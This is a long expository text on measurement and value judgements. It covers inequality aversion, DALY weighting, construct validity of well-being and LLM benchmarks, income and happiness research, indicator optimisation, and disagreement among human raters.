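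Lorenz curves often cross in practice. When Atkinson applied his index to several countries, their ranking changed substantially as he raised ε. When two countries' curves cross, which one is more equal depends on the standard chosen.

### Looking for ε in the data

Economists have tried to estimate ε instead of choosing it. *The Atlas of Inequality Aversion* (Kot and Paradowski, 2022) reviews these attempts and finds little agreement. Researchers who ask survey respondents about the leaky bucket usually get low values, such as 0.25 or 0.5.

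Other researchers work backwards from income tax. They assume that a government sets its tax rates so that everyone gives up the same amount of utility. It then follows that

ε = ln(1 − marginal tax rate)/ln(1 − average tax rate)

An average tax rate of 20 per cent on someone's income, with 30 per cent on the next dollar she earns, would imply an ε of about 1.6. Evans (2005) applied this method to 20 rich countries and got values from 1 for Ireland to 1.79 for Austria. A is more equal than B under the survey values and the Irish one, but B is more equal under the Austrian one. A third group of researchers assumed that every country acts to reach the same level of Atkinson's index. They tried seven possible levels and got values of ε from 0.194 to 193.

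Kot and Paradowski produce 388 estimates of ε for 55 countries, using only data on incomes after taxes and benefits. They assume that in a democracy this income distribution reflects what society prefers, because voters chose the policies behind it. They then fit a smooth curve to the incomes and calculate the range of ε for which the welfare formula gives a finite result. The range runs from 0 to a limit that depends on the curve's shape among the very poor. They have no information about where ε lies in this range, so they take the midpoint.

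This procedure assumes a value judgement more than it observes one. A country's incomes also depend on technology, tax evasion and lobbying, so a country may have an unequal distribution that most voters dislike. Even if voters had chosen the distribution, the data would supply only the limit. If the limit were 4, the estimate would be 2, but the incomes would give no reason to prefer 2 to 1 or 3, and using 1 or 3 would rank A and B in opposite ways. The limit itself comes from the smooth curve. Kot and Paradowski acknowledge that welfare is finite for any actual list of positive incomes, whatever ε is.

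They also report that greater aversion goes with lower inequality in about 90 per cent of cases. This is weak support for the method, because they calculated both quantities from the same incomes.

The surveys come closer to observing a value judgement, because researchers ask people directly how large a leak they would accept. But a statistical office that adopted the average answer as its ε would face the same objection as researchers who adopt the majority's definition of well-being.

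### Years of life lost and years lived with illness

Health statisticians have to compare diseases that kill with diseases that disable. They do so with the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which its developers introduced in 1993 to measure the global burden of disease. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, set out the current calculation, which has two parts:

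Years of life lost = deaths at a given age × remaining life expectancy at that age

Years lived with disability = people with the condition × disability weight × duration in years

The disability weight runs from 0 for perfect health to 1 for a state as bad as death. A death with 20 years of life remaining adds 20 DALYs. A hundred people who spend a year with a condition weighted at 0.2 also add 20.

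*Quantifying the burden of disease* (Murray, 1994) describes four "key social choices" in designing any indicator of disease burden: how many years of life are lost to a death at each age, how much a year of life is worth at different ages, how disability compares with death, and how much the future counts relative to the present.

### Discounting and age weights

Until 2010 the Global Burden of Disease study, the main user of DALYs, discounted future years at 3 per cent. A healthy year ten years from now then counts 26 per cent less than one today, as *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* explains. If r is the discount rate, a moment t years ahead has a weight of e^(−rt), and adding up these weights over L lost years gives

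(1 − e^(−rL))/r

At a discount rate r of 0.03, 60 lost years count as 27.8 and 20 lost years count as 15.0. Discounting therefore reduces the weight of the longer loss from three times that of the shorter one to less than twice. No loss can exceed 33.3 discounted years, however long it lasts.

The early studies also weighted each year by the age at which someone would have lived it. The weight at age x was

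C × x × e^(−βx)

*Economic Costs Associated with Motorbike Accidents in Kathmandu, Nepal* gives the standard constants, 0.1658 for C and 0.04 for β. The weight is 0 at birth and 0.68 at age 5, peaks at 1.52 at age 25, and falls to 0.71 at age 70. Statisticians apply both adjustments to someone who dies at age a by multiplying the age weight by the discount factor and adding up the result from a to a + L.

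Suppose a health ministry can afford only one of two programmes. One would prevent 10 deaths at age 20, with 60 years of life lost per death, and the other would prevent 25 deaths at age 60, with 20 years lost per death.

| Method | One death at 20 | One death at 60 | 10 deaths at 20 | 25 deaths at 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain years | 60 | 20 | 600 | 500 |
| 3% discounting | 27.8 | 15.0 | 278 | 376 |
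| Age weights | 66.1 | 14.2 | 661 | 356 |
| Both | 35.0 | 11.0 | 350 | 274 |

Discounting alone reverses the choice in favour of the older group, and adding age weights reverses it again. The plain count and the fully adjusted count therefore lead to the same choice of programme here, but they rank infants differently. A newborn who loses 80 years counts for more than a 20-year-old who loses 60 in the plain count, but for less after both adjustments (33.0 against 35.0).

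Schroeder reports in *Value choices in summary measures of population health* that the designers defended age weights on the grounds that the well-being of some age groups is "instrumental in making society flourish". Murray defended discounting because he feared that, without it, present generations might have to make excessive sacrifices for future ones. Both reasons are ethical. The 28 million lost years that the 1990 study attributed to malaria were a weighted total, which differs from the number of calendar years lost.

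Some researchers accepted only one of the two adjustments. *Burden of disease in Thailand* kept the 3 per cent discount rate but rejected age weights, on the grounds that children and older people should not count for less than adults. The adjustments can change the total substantially for the same patients. For people with sleeping sickness in Zambia, *Estimating the economic and social consequences for patients* reports 285.2 DALYs with neither adjustment, 336.1 with age weights alone and 221.5 with both.

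Arnesen and Kapiriri (2004), in *Can the value choices in DALYs influence global priority-setting?*, tested how much such choices affect a comparison between diseases by recalculating the burden of major depression and of developmental disability due to malnutrition with different age weights, disability weights and discount rates. The disability's share of the combined burden rose from 14 to 90 per cent. A disability that begins in infancy is especially sensitive to these choices, because the age weights are lowest for the earliest years and discounting reduces the weight of the decades that follow. A change this large could alter how a health budget is spent, though a comparison of two conditions can't show how often rankings would reverse across a whole burden study.

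Arnesen and Kapiriri were more troubled by the lack of transparency, because readers of a published DALY total can't tell how much of it comes from the weights. They recommended publishing the years of life lost to a disease and the years lived with it separately, without weights. A ministry with one budget would still have to decide how many years of depression matter as much as one death.

The 2010 Global Burden of Disease study dropped discounting and age weights. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, the aim was to make DALYs simpler to calculate and interpret. Schroeder adds that Murray and his colleagues no longer accepted their earlier argument for discounting and wanted the DALY to be "a strict summary measure of population health".

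Turner and colleagues report that economists who assess whether a treatment is worth its cost often still discount the DALYs it averts, most commonly at 3 per cent. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has recommended that such assessments give results both with health discounted at 3 per cent and with health undiscounted. Economists also often use local life expectancy, whereas the burden study uses a single global table. The same death can therefore count for 60 DALYs in a burden study and fewer than 30 in an assessment of the vaccine that would have prevented it.

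### Whether the present DALY is only a description

The researchers who run the burden study now present the DALY mainly as a description of health. *The Devils in the DALY* (2020) argues that the measure "remains largely evaluative" even without the two adjustments.

One objection is that equal age weights are as much a value judgement as unequal ones, since they treat a year at 20 as worth the same as a year at 90. Schroeder rejects this with an analogy. Someone who measures the floor area of an apartment need not believe that a square foot of closet is as valuable as a square foot of kitchen. She would assume that only if she chose her apartment by area alone. Similarly, a statistician can count lost years without claiming that they all matter equally.

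This is convincing for a plain count of years, but less so when the same researchers publish the result as a ranking of the world's leading causes of "burden", because readers will take the top items to be the worst. The researchers themselves have noted that such rankings influence how people see priorities.

Schroeder calls a measure value-laden only if its designers had value-based reasons for building it as they did. For example, two economists might discount a vaccine's benefits at the same rate and get identical figures. An economist who does this because each year brings a 3 per cent chance of a cheap cure makes no value choice, but one who does it because she thinks we owe more to our contemporaries does. Schroeder adopts this demanding criterion because a measure that counts as value-laden even by this standard is hard to defend as value-free. He finds at least eight value choices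 across versions of the DALY, some of which remain.

The clearest value judgement is the choice of life expectancy. The burden study assigns the same loss to the death of a 40-year-old woman in Kigali as to the death of a 40-year-old woman in Paris. Murray refused to estimate how long each woman would otherwise have lived, because the death in Kigali would then count for less. At each age, the study now uses the longest remaining life expectancy on record in any country. The World Health Organization's page *Disability weights, discounting and age weighting of DALYs* acknowledges that "egalitarian principles are explicitly built into" the measure. This is a good reason for the choice, but the result measures how far each life fell short of an ideal rather than how many more years the woman in Kigali would have had.

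The study used to give women a slightly longer standard life expectancy than men, on biological grounds. It now uses one table for both sexes. This change simplified the method but also added a value judgement, since its researchers wrote that they made it partly because society should not have lower aspirations for men's health.

The rankings depend on how researchers group diseases. In the 2010 study they listed cancers by site, and the highest-ranked, lung cancer, came 22nd. If they had grouped all cancers together, cancer would have come first. They said they chose groups with "programmatic or public health significance". Schroeder reasonably takes this choice to involve a view of what public health programmes are for.

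Schroeder's argument about timing is weaker. Suppose a vaccine has ended new cases of paralysis from polio, but thousands of survivors still live with it. A count of the disability that began this year gives zero, while a count of the disability that people live with this year includes all the survivors. The study switched from the first count to the second in 2010 because its researchers thought it more useful for planning. Schroeder sees a value judgement in this switch, but it only determined which quantity they measured, and both counts can be accurate.

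The hardest case is the disability weights. In the 1996 version, a small group of health professionals set them by the person trade-off, which compares extending the lives of healthy people with extending those of people who have some condition. If someone considers a year of life for 1,000 healthy people equal to a year for 2,000 blind people, she implies a weight of 0.5 for blindness. This procedure openly elicits a value judgement, and many critics objected to it.

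For the 2010 study, researchers asked more than 30,000 people a different question, according to *Estimating the effectiveness of a hospital's interventions in India*. Respondents read about two hypothetical people and chose the healthier one. The researchers wanted to separate loss of health from loss of well-being, which varies with a person's surroundings. Turner and colleagues report that answers were consistent across very different countries, which some had thought unlikely. Critics reply that people agree because the question is so narrow. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* cites contrary evidence from a household survey in Cape Town, which produced significantly different weights.

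If health is a quantity that people can perceive, the new weights may be purely descriptive. The philosopher Daniel Hausman denies that health can be quantified in this way. Schroeder finds his argument persuasive but thinks the weights could still be value-free, because the researchers are at least trying to measure a quantity. This shows the limits of judging weights by researchers' motives. A weight of 0.2 makes five years of illness equal to one year lost to death. It is hard to see what fact about health could make 0.2 correct, rather than 0.1 or 0.3, unless the weight reflects how bad people think the illness is.

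Narrowing the question to health also has a drawback. Turner and colleagues note that critics consider the weight for blindness too low. A blind person may be in good health, so respondents have little reason to call her much less healthy than someone who can see, even if blindness greatly restricts her life where she lives. Before 2010 the weights were meant to capture some of that restriction. Leaving it out makes the DALY more descriptive but less useful to a ministry deciding whether to pay for cataract surgery.

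In Nagel's terms, the current DALY can be a characterizing judgement, an estimate of how far a population falls short of an ideal in which everyone lives to old age in full health. But its designers chose that ideal, and how much weight to give illness relative to death, partly for ethical reasons. A country that made different choices could get a different list of its worst diseases from the same medical records.

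## Choosing indicators when there is no independent check

Nobody can observe well-being, intelligence or helpfulness directly. Researchers must judge how well answers to questions, test scores and records of behaviour indicate these properties, with no independent record to check them against. By contrast, statisticians who disagree about how to weigh a death against an illness can still agree on how many people died.

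Psychologists met this problem in personality testing. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed an approach that researchers still follow, which is to check whether an indicator behaves as a theory of the property predicts. If anxious people sleep badly and therapy calms them, then people who score high on an anxiety questionnaire should sleep badly, and their scores should fall after therapy. Cronbach and Meehl called the set of expected connections a nomological network.

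The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron think this approach is sound in principle. Their paper *Is Construct Validation Valid?* (2016) compares it with the way physicists learned to measure temperature. Physicists repeatedly corrected both their concept of temperature and their thermometers, each in light of the other, rather than settling the concept first.

### What each check takes for granted

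Researchers now collect several kinds of evidence for construct validity. Each kind assumes that some part of the standard is already in place.

Content validity is the extent to which indicators cover all the important parts of a concept. To check it, a reviewer compares the indicators with a list of those parts, so she needs a standard for what matters before she can begin. If her list includes companionship, the care home's two indicators, mood and daily decisions, are incomplete.

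Statistics cannot determine which indicators to include, because an indicator can have a distinctive statistical pattern without mattering much to anyone's life. The Positive and Negative Affect Scale, a popular questionnaire about emotions, asks people how well 20 words describe their feelings. Its designers started with a long list of English mood words and shortened it by factor analysis, a method that finds groups of answers that rise and fall together. They settled on 20 words because a longer list would have given much the same results. As Alexandrova and Haybron point out, the final list includes "attentive" and "alert" but leaves out joy, sadness, anxiety and peace of mind.

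Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same thing. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the idea to tests of mathematical reasoning such as MATH and FrontierMath. If these tests measure the same ability, their scores should rise and fall together from one model to the next. The simplest mathematical form of the idea is a latent factor model. For two measures with scores x₁ and x₂, it is

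x₁ = λ₁f + e₁

x₂ = λ₂f + e₂

Here f is the unobserved factor that both measures share, λ₁ and λ₂ are the strengths of its influence on x₁ and x₂, and e₁ and e₂ are errors. If f, x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1, and the errors are unrelated to f and to each other, the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is λ₁λ₂. If both strengths were 0.8, the correlation would be 0.64.

That is close to what psychologists find for the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which Ed Diener and his colleagues introduced in 1985. People rate their agreement with five statements about their lives. *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* (2019) reports that the scores correlate at 0.62 to 0.68 with two older single-question measures. But the equations don't show that f is satisfaction. It could partly be halo bias, a general habit of describing oneself favourably, which would raise the scores on all three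 measures.

Diener's team used a separate questionnaire to check for socially desirable answering, and found that its scores had a correlation of only 0.02 with life satisfaction. *Construct Validity of the Satisfaction with Life Scale* argues that this questionnaire actually measures agreeableness and conscientiousness, so the result doesn't rule out halo bias. Researchers can rely on convergent evidence only as far as they already have reason to trust the measures used for comparison.

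Discriminant validity requires that scores not correlate closely with things the measure is not about. To test for it, a researcher has to know what the concept excludes. Diener's team expected scores on their life satisfaction scale to correlate less with self-esteem and with measures of emotion alone than with other overall judgements of life, and they did. This is good evidence for the scale as a measure of life satisfaction. But a hedonist, who believes that well-being consists of pleasant experience, would want a measure of well-being to correlate closely with emotion, so the lower correlation with emotion gives her a reason not to use the scale to measure well-being.

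A measure has predictive validity if it forecasts something else, as when entrance exam results predict whether applicants will pass their first year at university. This can be the most convincing check, because the outcome is a separate fact from the measure. But someone must decide which outcome would show that the property was there. If care home residents who make more of their own decisions live longer, that supports counting decisions as a measure of autonomy for anyone who values autonomy because it keeps people healthy, but a resident who values it because she wants to run her own life may not care about its effect on health.

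The psychologist Samuel Messick argued that researchers should also examine the consequences of using a test, which others now call consequential validity. He thought harm counted against a test's validity only if it came from a fault in the measurement, such as an omitted part of the concept. Suppose the town pays each wing of the care home according to its average mood score, and staff begin to neglect residents with dementia, who cannot answer the evening question. This harm would count against the score because it comes from leaving those residents out. Closing a wing because its residents really were unhappy might be cruel, but it would not show that the score was wrong. To apply this check, an evaluator has to decide which effects are harmful as well as define the property.

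### Questionnaires checked against questionnaires

Alexandrova objects that psychologists use only part of the evidence that Cronbach and Meehl's approach calls for. They are supposed to test a well-being questionnaire against everything people know about well-being. In practice, Alexandrova writes in *Is Well-being a Number?*, they test it against "mostly just other similar questionnaires or else readily observable behaviour". They leave out philosophical work on what makes a life go well because they regard it as unscientific.

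The psychometricians who design and test such scales can reply that they look beyond questionnaires. In 1985 two trained interviewers talked with 53 elderly people in Illinois and then rated their well-being. The ratings correlated at 0.43 with the Satisfaction with Life Scale, so each accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in the other. Alexandrova and Haybron note that psychologists consider this correlation adequate. Researchers have since compared people's scores with reports from those close to them, and defenders of the scale say that its scores relate to money, relationships and suicide in plausible ways.

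Psychometricians have also dealt with one of the most damaging objections to life satisfaction scales. Early experiments suggested that finding a coin, or being reminded of the weather, could drastically change how satisfied people said they were. Alexandrova (2017) reports in *Fitting Science To Values And Values To Science* that later researchers could not replicate these effects. They established this through better experiments and did not need a theory of the good life.

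As Alexandrova and Haybron observe, researchers often present satisfaction scales and emotion scales as rough measures of how well people are doing overall, and then they need a reason for choosing one over the other. Researchers who report satisfaction only as satisfaction can fairly reply that this is what their scale measures, and that psychologists are not trained to build theories of well-being.

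Alexandrova and Haybron mainly argue that two measures that disagree can both pass the usual checks. They imagine measures A and B, which both correlate with money, relationships, health and work. Relationships matter more than money on A, while the reverse is true on B. Both sets of correlations look plausible, because common sense includes almost every possible view about whether money makes people happy. A psychologist could therefore declare both measures valid, even if only one is right about well-being.

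The 2012 *World Happiness Report* noted that people's evaluations of their lives follow income, good government and freedom more closely than their emotions do. Some researchers took this as a sign that life evaluation is the better measure. But Diener and his colleagues had found in 2010 that emotions are more closely related to whether people were treated with respect, had friends to count on and chose how to spend their time. If those things matter most, the emotion measure is better. The reasoning is also circular, because a researcher who picks a measure for its strong correlation with income cannot then use it to discover how much income matters.

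Alexandrova and Haybron propose a further check, which they call normative validity. Researchers would have to explain why what they measure matters for well-being, and a measure would be less credible if no theory of well-being made that thing important. This would expose weak choices, such as choosing "alert" over joy. It would not settle the hard cases because philosophers disagree, as they acknowledge, about how much life satisfaction matters. A hedonist and someone who equates well-being with getting what one wants could both apply the check carefully and still choose different questionnaires.

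### Health costs as an indicator of health needs

When people agree on what an indicator is supposed to measure, researchers can show that it has failed. In American health care, for example, hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help. Algorithms of this type affect millions of patients. One that was widely used gave each patient a risk score.

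Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm*, studied an algorithm that predicted what a patient's care would cost. Its users treated this score as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The score understated their need because, as Obermeyer and colleagues explain, Black patients have poorer access to care, so less money is spent on them than on white patients with the same level of need.

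Suppose two patients are equally ill, but hospitals will spend $10,000 on one and $7,000 on the other because the second has more trouble getting appointments. An algorithm that uses predicted spending to measure need will rank the second patient as less needy, even if its predictions are perfect. The $3,000 gap is a bias that more data would not remove, and it changes who gets help because it affects one group more than the other.

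Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the algorithm's disparity would more than double the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help, from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The algorithm's designers could have cited good evidence that it predicted cost. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* warns that convenient and seemingly effective proxies like cost may be an important source of bias in many other settings. Separate evidence from signs of illness, which nearly everyone accepts as closer to need than a hospital bill, exposed the fault.

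Hardly anyone thinks that a patient needs less help because hospitals have spent less on her. That was enough to show that spending was the wrong indicator of need, even without a complete definition of it. Doctors could still disagree about whether the patients who need help most are the sickest or those who would benefit most from extra care. An insurer that wanted only to forecast its bills would have had no reason to object to the score.

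### Income and two kinds of well-being

Research on whether money makes people happy lacks this kind of agreement. Some scientists think the choice of indicator hardly matters, because happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of flourishing are all correlated. On their view, a researcher may as well use whichever is easiest to measure. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, answers that different aspects of well-being relate differently to income, and cites the most famous study in the field as evidence.

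In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (2010), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey in the United States from 2008 and 2009. They distinguished emotional well-being from life evaluation. Emotional well-being is the quality of everyday experience, which Gallup measured by asking people whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry and sadness during a lot of the previous day. Life evaluation is what people think of their lives as a whole, which Gallup measured by asking them to place themselves on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best.

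Each doubling of income went with a similar gain in life evaluation. Emotional well-being also rose with income, but only up to around $75,000 a year. People with household incomes above $120,000 scored 0.23 points higher on the life evaluation ladder than people with $90,000 to $120,000. On a 0 to 1 scale of positive feelings, the two groups differed by 0.0035, too little to distinguish from chance even with more than 110,000 people. The $75,000 figure is only the midpoint of the income band in which the levelling off seemed to occur, so it deserves less attention than it has had.

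The choice of concept also affected other comparisons. Among about 150 countries, the United States ranked ninth on the ladder, but it had only the 89th-lowest level of worry and the fifth-highest level of stress. A college degree mattered about half as much for ladder scores as a roughly fourfold difference in income, but it made almost no difference to positive feelings. Spending a day alone had an association with positive feelings seven times as large as that of the income difference, but its association with ladder scores was smaller than income's. Kahneman and Deaton caution that being alone may have had a larger association with feelings because the questions about both concerned the previous day.

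The psychologist Matthew Killingsworth suspected that the plateau came from how Gallup had measured emotions. For *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021), he used an app to ask 33,391 employed American adults "How do you feel right now?" at random moments of the day. They answered on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". He collected about 1.7 million answers, roughly 52 per person.

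Killingsworth found no plateau. Feelings improved with the logarithm of income at almost the same rate below $80,000 a year (a slope of 0.109) as above it (0.110). His participants were not a representative sample, but their life satisfaction rose with income in the same way as in representative surveys.

His explanation was a ceiling effect. In the studies that found a plateau, over 70 per cent of the poorest respondents' answers about positive feelings were already at the top of the scale, and at higher incomes the share was well over 80 per cent. Someone who has already answered yes to a question about enjoyment cannot give a higher answer when she becomes happier. On Killingsworth's continuous scale, only 5.5 per cent of answers were at the top.

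| Concept | Instrument | Average at high incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional well-being | Yes/no questions about yesterday (2010) | Levels off at about $75,000 |
| Emotional well-being | Continuous scale at random moments (2021) | Keeps rising |
| Life evaluation | Ladder from 0 to 10 (2010) | Keeps rising |
| Life evaluation | Continuous scale (2021) | Keeps rising |

Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to resolve the conflict, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They agreed that both had tried to measure emotional well-being and that Killingsworth had the better instrument. They reanalyzed his data, looking separately at happier and less happy people within each income band.

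*Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) found that the plateau was real but confined to roughly the least happy 15 to 20 per cent. At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope was 1.90 for incomes up to $100,000. Above that it was 0.34, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At the 30th percentile the slope hardly changed, from 1.33 to 1.21. Among the happiest people, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below. These opposite bends roughly cancelled out in the average, which is why Killingsworth had seen a straight line.

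Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers compared the Gallup questions to a memory test that nearly every healthy person passes. Such a test can show how severe someone's dementia is, but it can't distinguish an average memory from an excellent one. They concluded that the yes/no questions likewise measured unhappiness, and that Kahneman and Deaton had been wrong to call them a measure of happiness. Deaton did not take part in this work and has not endorsed its conclusion.

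The plateau in average emotional well-being therefore came from the instrument. Both sides could recognize this because they had agreed on a concept and on which method measured it better. *Economic development and emotional well-being*, which covers 33 European countries, also supports the importance of the instrument. It uses graded questions about several emotions and finds a clear link between emotional well-being and national income. It suggests that poor measures may explain some of the weaker results in earlier work. Results still differ between instruments, however. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites analyses of the American Time Use Survey that found no relationship between income and daily happiness.

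Some of the difference in how income relates to emotional well-being and life evaluation came from the choice of concept. Killingsworth measured both on similar continuous scales, and the logarithm of income still correlated at 0.17 with life satisfaction but only 0.09 with momentary feelings. Alexandrova is right that money looks more or less important depending on the concept, though the contrast is milder than it appeared in 2010, when income above $75,000 seemed to make no difference to people's feelings. Both correlations are weak. In the joint analysis, median happiness was only about five points lower at $15,000 a year than at $250,000, on a 100-point scale.

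In the joint analysis, whether higher incomes above $100,000 do any good depends on whether a government looks at average happiness or at the least happy fifth. More data cannot settle which measure it should use, and the choice is of the same kind as choosing the value of ε in Atkinson's index of inequality. The three researchers agree about the slopes, and a reader who cares mainly about misery can accept all of them and still say that the plateau is what matters. But the researchers compared different people at different incomes and did not follow anyone whose income changed, so their results do not show that a pay rise above that level would leave an unhappy person as unhappy as before.

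### How benchmark designers justify their indicators

Designers of language-model benchmarks face a similar problem when they name a test after an ability such as reasoning or a quality such as harmlessness. Bean and colleagues reviewed articles on these benchmarks and found that most defined the concept being tested, though the definitions were often contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured the concept.

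The evidence was often indirect. In 35.2 per cent of the articles, the designers compared their benchmark with others on a similar topic, and in 31.2 per cent with a more realistic setting. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Alexandrova's complaint about questionnaires therefore applies to many benchmarks too. It applies especially to the 7.7 per cent whose designers took all their questions from a single existing benchmark, because two tests that share questions tend to agree whatever they measure.

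Some of the faults that Bean and colleagues describe are ordinary measurement errors, which designers could fix without settling any dispute about values. Questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators, use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to how it will handle larger numbers. In 21.1 per cent of the benchmarks, models had to give answers in a particular format, so a model could lose marks for bad formatting on a test of something else. Only 16 per cent of the articles included a statistical test or an estimate of uncertainty when comparing results.

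A contested concept is harder to deal with. Bean and colleagues advise designers to state one definition, say what it leaves out and measure its parts separately. They consider GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, generally valid as a test of school mathematics but less clearly so as a test of logical reasoning. Studies of how models perform on other reasoning tasks could narrow this disagreement about how far an ability extends. But if two designers disagree about whether a harmless model would refuse to explain how a poison works, studies of its answers may not bring them closer to agreement, because the designers may want different behaviour from the model.

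Bean and colleagues may have missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

### What happens when people optimize an indicator

Validity checks usually describe how an indicator behaves before anyone has a strong reason to raise it. Suppose the care home's staff have ten spare hours a week. They spend a hours on concerts and outings, which improve residents' mood, and b hours helping residents to do things for themselves, which increases their autonomy. Each extra hour of either activity does less good than the one before. If the standard counts mood and autonomy equally, the total good done could be

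value = √a + √b, where a + b = 10

The home reports only residents' mood, so its indicator is √a.

| Hours on mood (a) | Hours on autonomy (b) | Indicator | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Value is highest when staff divide their time equally. Moving a little time from autonomy to mood adds value at a rate of 1/(2√a) and removes it at a rate of 1/(2√b). The two rates are equal only when a and b are both 5.

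A researcher might study homes that spend between one and five hours on mood and correctly find that those with higher mood scores are better homes. If the town then started to pay managers by their mood scores because of this finding, a manager who had divided ten hours equally might put all ten into concerts. Residents would really be in a better mood, and the indicator would rise by 41 per cent, from 2.24 to 3.16, without anyone falsifying anything. But value would fall by 29 per cent, from 4.47 to 3.16.

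Someone who gives autonomy no weight sees only the 41 per cent improvement. For people in between, suppose autonomy counts k times as much as mood, so that value is √a + k√b. Spending all ten hours on concerts is then better than dividing them equally if √10 is greater than √5(1 + k), which holds when k is below about 0.41. A daughter who counts autonomy half as much as mood would say that the manager had gamed the score. One who counts it a third as much would say that the home had improved, though she would still prefer the staff to spend an hour a week on autonomy.

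Some ways of raising a score are gaming by any standard. If nurses coach residents to answer "nine" every evening, the score rises without any improvement in mood, which misleads even someone who cares only about mood. Benchmark contamination, in which test questions or close copies of them get into a model's training data, is another example. Bean and colleagues report that models do significantly worse on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, probably because they had seen some of the originals. A developer who wants a model only for school mathematics has as much reason to object as one who wants it to reason well in general.

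Bean and colleagues also describe a slower process that can happen without leaked questions. When many developers try to improve on the same benchmark, they keep the techniques that raise its score, and over time their methods come to suit that test. An evaluator can detect some of this with fresh questions of the same type. A similar check would not help with the care home, because new residents asked about their mood would give the same high scores. The town would notice that the concerts had reduced residents' autonomy only if it measured autonomy as well, and it would do that only if it already thought autonomy mattered.

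## Human raters as the measuring instrument

Whether a comment is toxic or a chatbot's answer is helpful depends partly on how people take it, so AI developers usually measure these properties by asking people. An evaluator writes guidelines that describe the property, and several raters apply them to each item. The majority answer becomes the gold label, the single rating the evaluator treats as correct. According to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), most projects use only three to five raters per item.

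Human rating is slow, so evaluators now often use an AI judge, a language model that rates the output of other models. They first test the judge against gold labels, the ratings that people have already given to a set of items. If the judge matches these labels often enough, they use it to rate thousands of items that no person will read. A fault in the gold labels can therefore lead evaluators to trust the wrong judge and affect every score it produces.

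### Three causes of disagreement

Suppose a reader comments under a news story that people who vote for a certain party "must have been dropped on their heads". Three raters call the comment toxic and two do not, so the gold label is "toxic". The two dissenters may have had different reasons for disagreeing.

One possibility is inattention. A tired rater may misread the comment or click the same button for everything. This is measurement error, and an evaluator can check for it by timing raters or showing them the same item twice.

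The guidelines may also be ambiguous. If they define toxicity as insulting a person or group but don't say whether a party's voters are a group, careful raters will interpret them differently. The evaluator can add a sentence to clarify this and ask the raters again.

Or the dissenters may have a different standard. They read the comment carefully, understood the question, and think crude mockery of voters is a normal part of politics. This is a specification disagreement, and asking them again would produce the same answers.

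A majority vote discards the minority's ratings, whatever caused the disagreement. This works well when the cause is inattention. If five raters each independently give the correct answer 80 per cent of the time, the majority will be correct 94 per cent of the time. That calculation assumes that there is a correct answer and that the raters are all trying to find it. When they have different standards, the vote only shows which standard is more common on the panel.

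Evaluators often can't tell afterwards which cause applied, because raters usually don't record which guideline led them to which label. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out this gap and proposes storing the guideline with each label. If one rater cited the rule about insults to groups and another cited an exception for political speech, the evaluator would know that the guidelines needed a rule for cases where the two conflict.

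### Guidelines that impose one standard or record many

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that evaluators should decide in advance whether they want raters' own opinions. Under prescriptive guidelines, raters apply one given standard, whether or not they share it. Under descriptive guidelines, they say what they think, as in a survey. A social media company needs prescriptive labels to enforce its content policy, while a researcher studying how views of hate speech vary needs descriptive ones.

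Under prescriptive guidelines, disagreement between raters is a sign that a rater made a mistake or that the guidelines have a gap, and the evaluator should fix whichever it is. Under descriptive guidelines, disagreement may be what the researcher wanted to find, but it can also come from inattentive raters, and there is no correct label to check their ratings against. Taking a majority vote over descriptive ratings defeats their purpose because it discards the minority opinions.

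Röttger and colleagues tested the contrast on 200 Twitter posts. They randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and each person labelled every post as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but received only a short definition.

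| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Most of the descriptive group's 73.9 per cent agreement is what chance alone would produce. The kappa of 0.20 implies a chance agreement of about 67 per cent, which raters would reach by answering at random if about four-fifths of all their answers were the same.

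The control group's result matters most for AI evaluation. People given a short definition agreed with each other no more than people asked how they felt, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. So evaluators who give raters a sentence or two about "toxicity" are probably collecting personal opinions, even if they believe they are applying a common definition.

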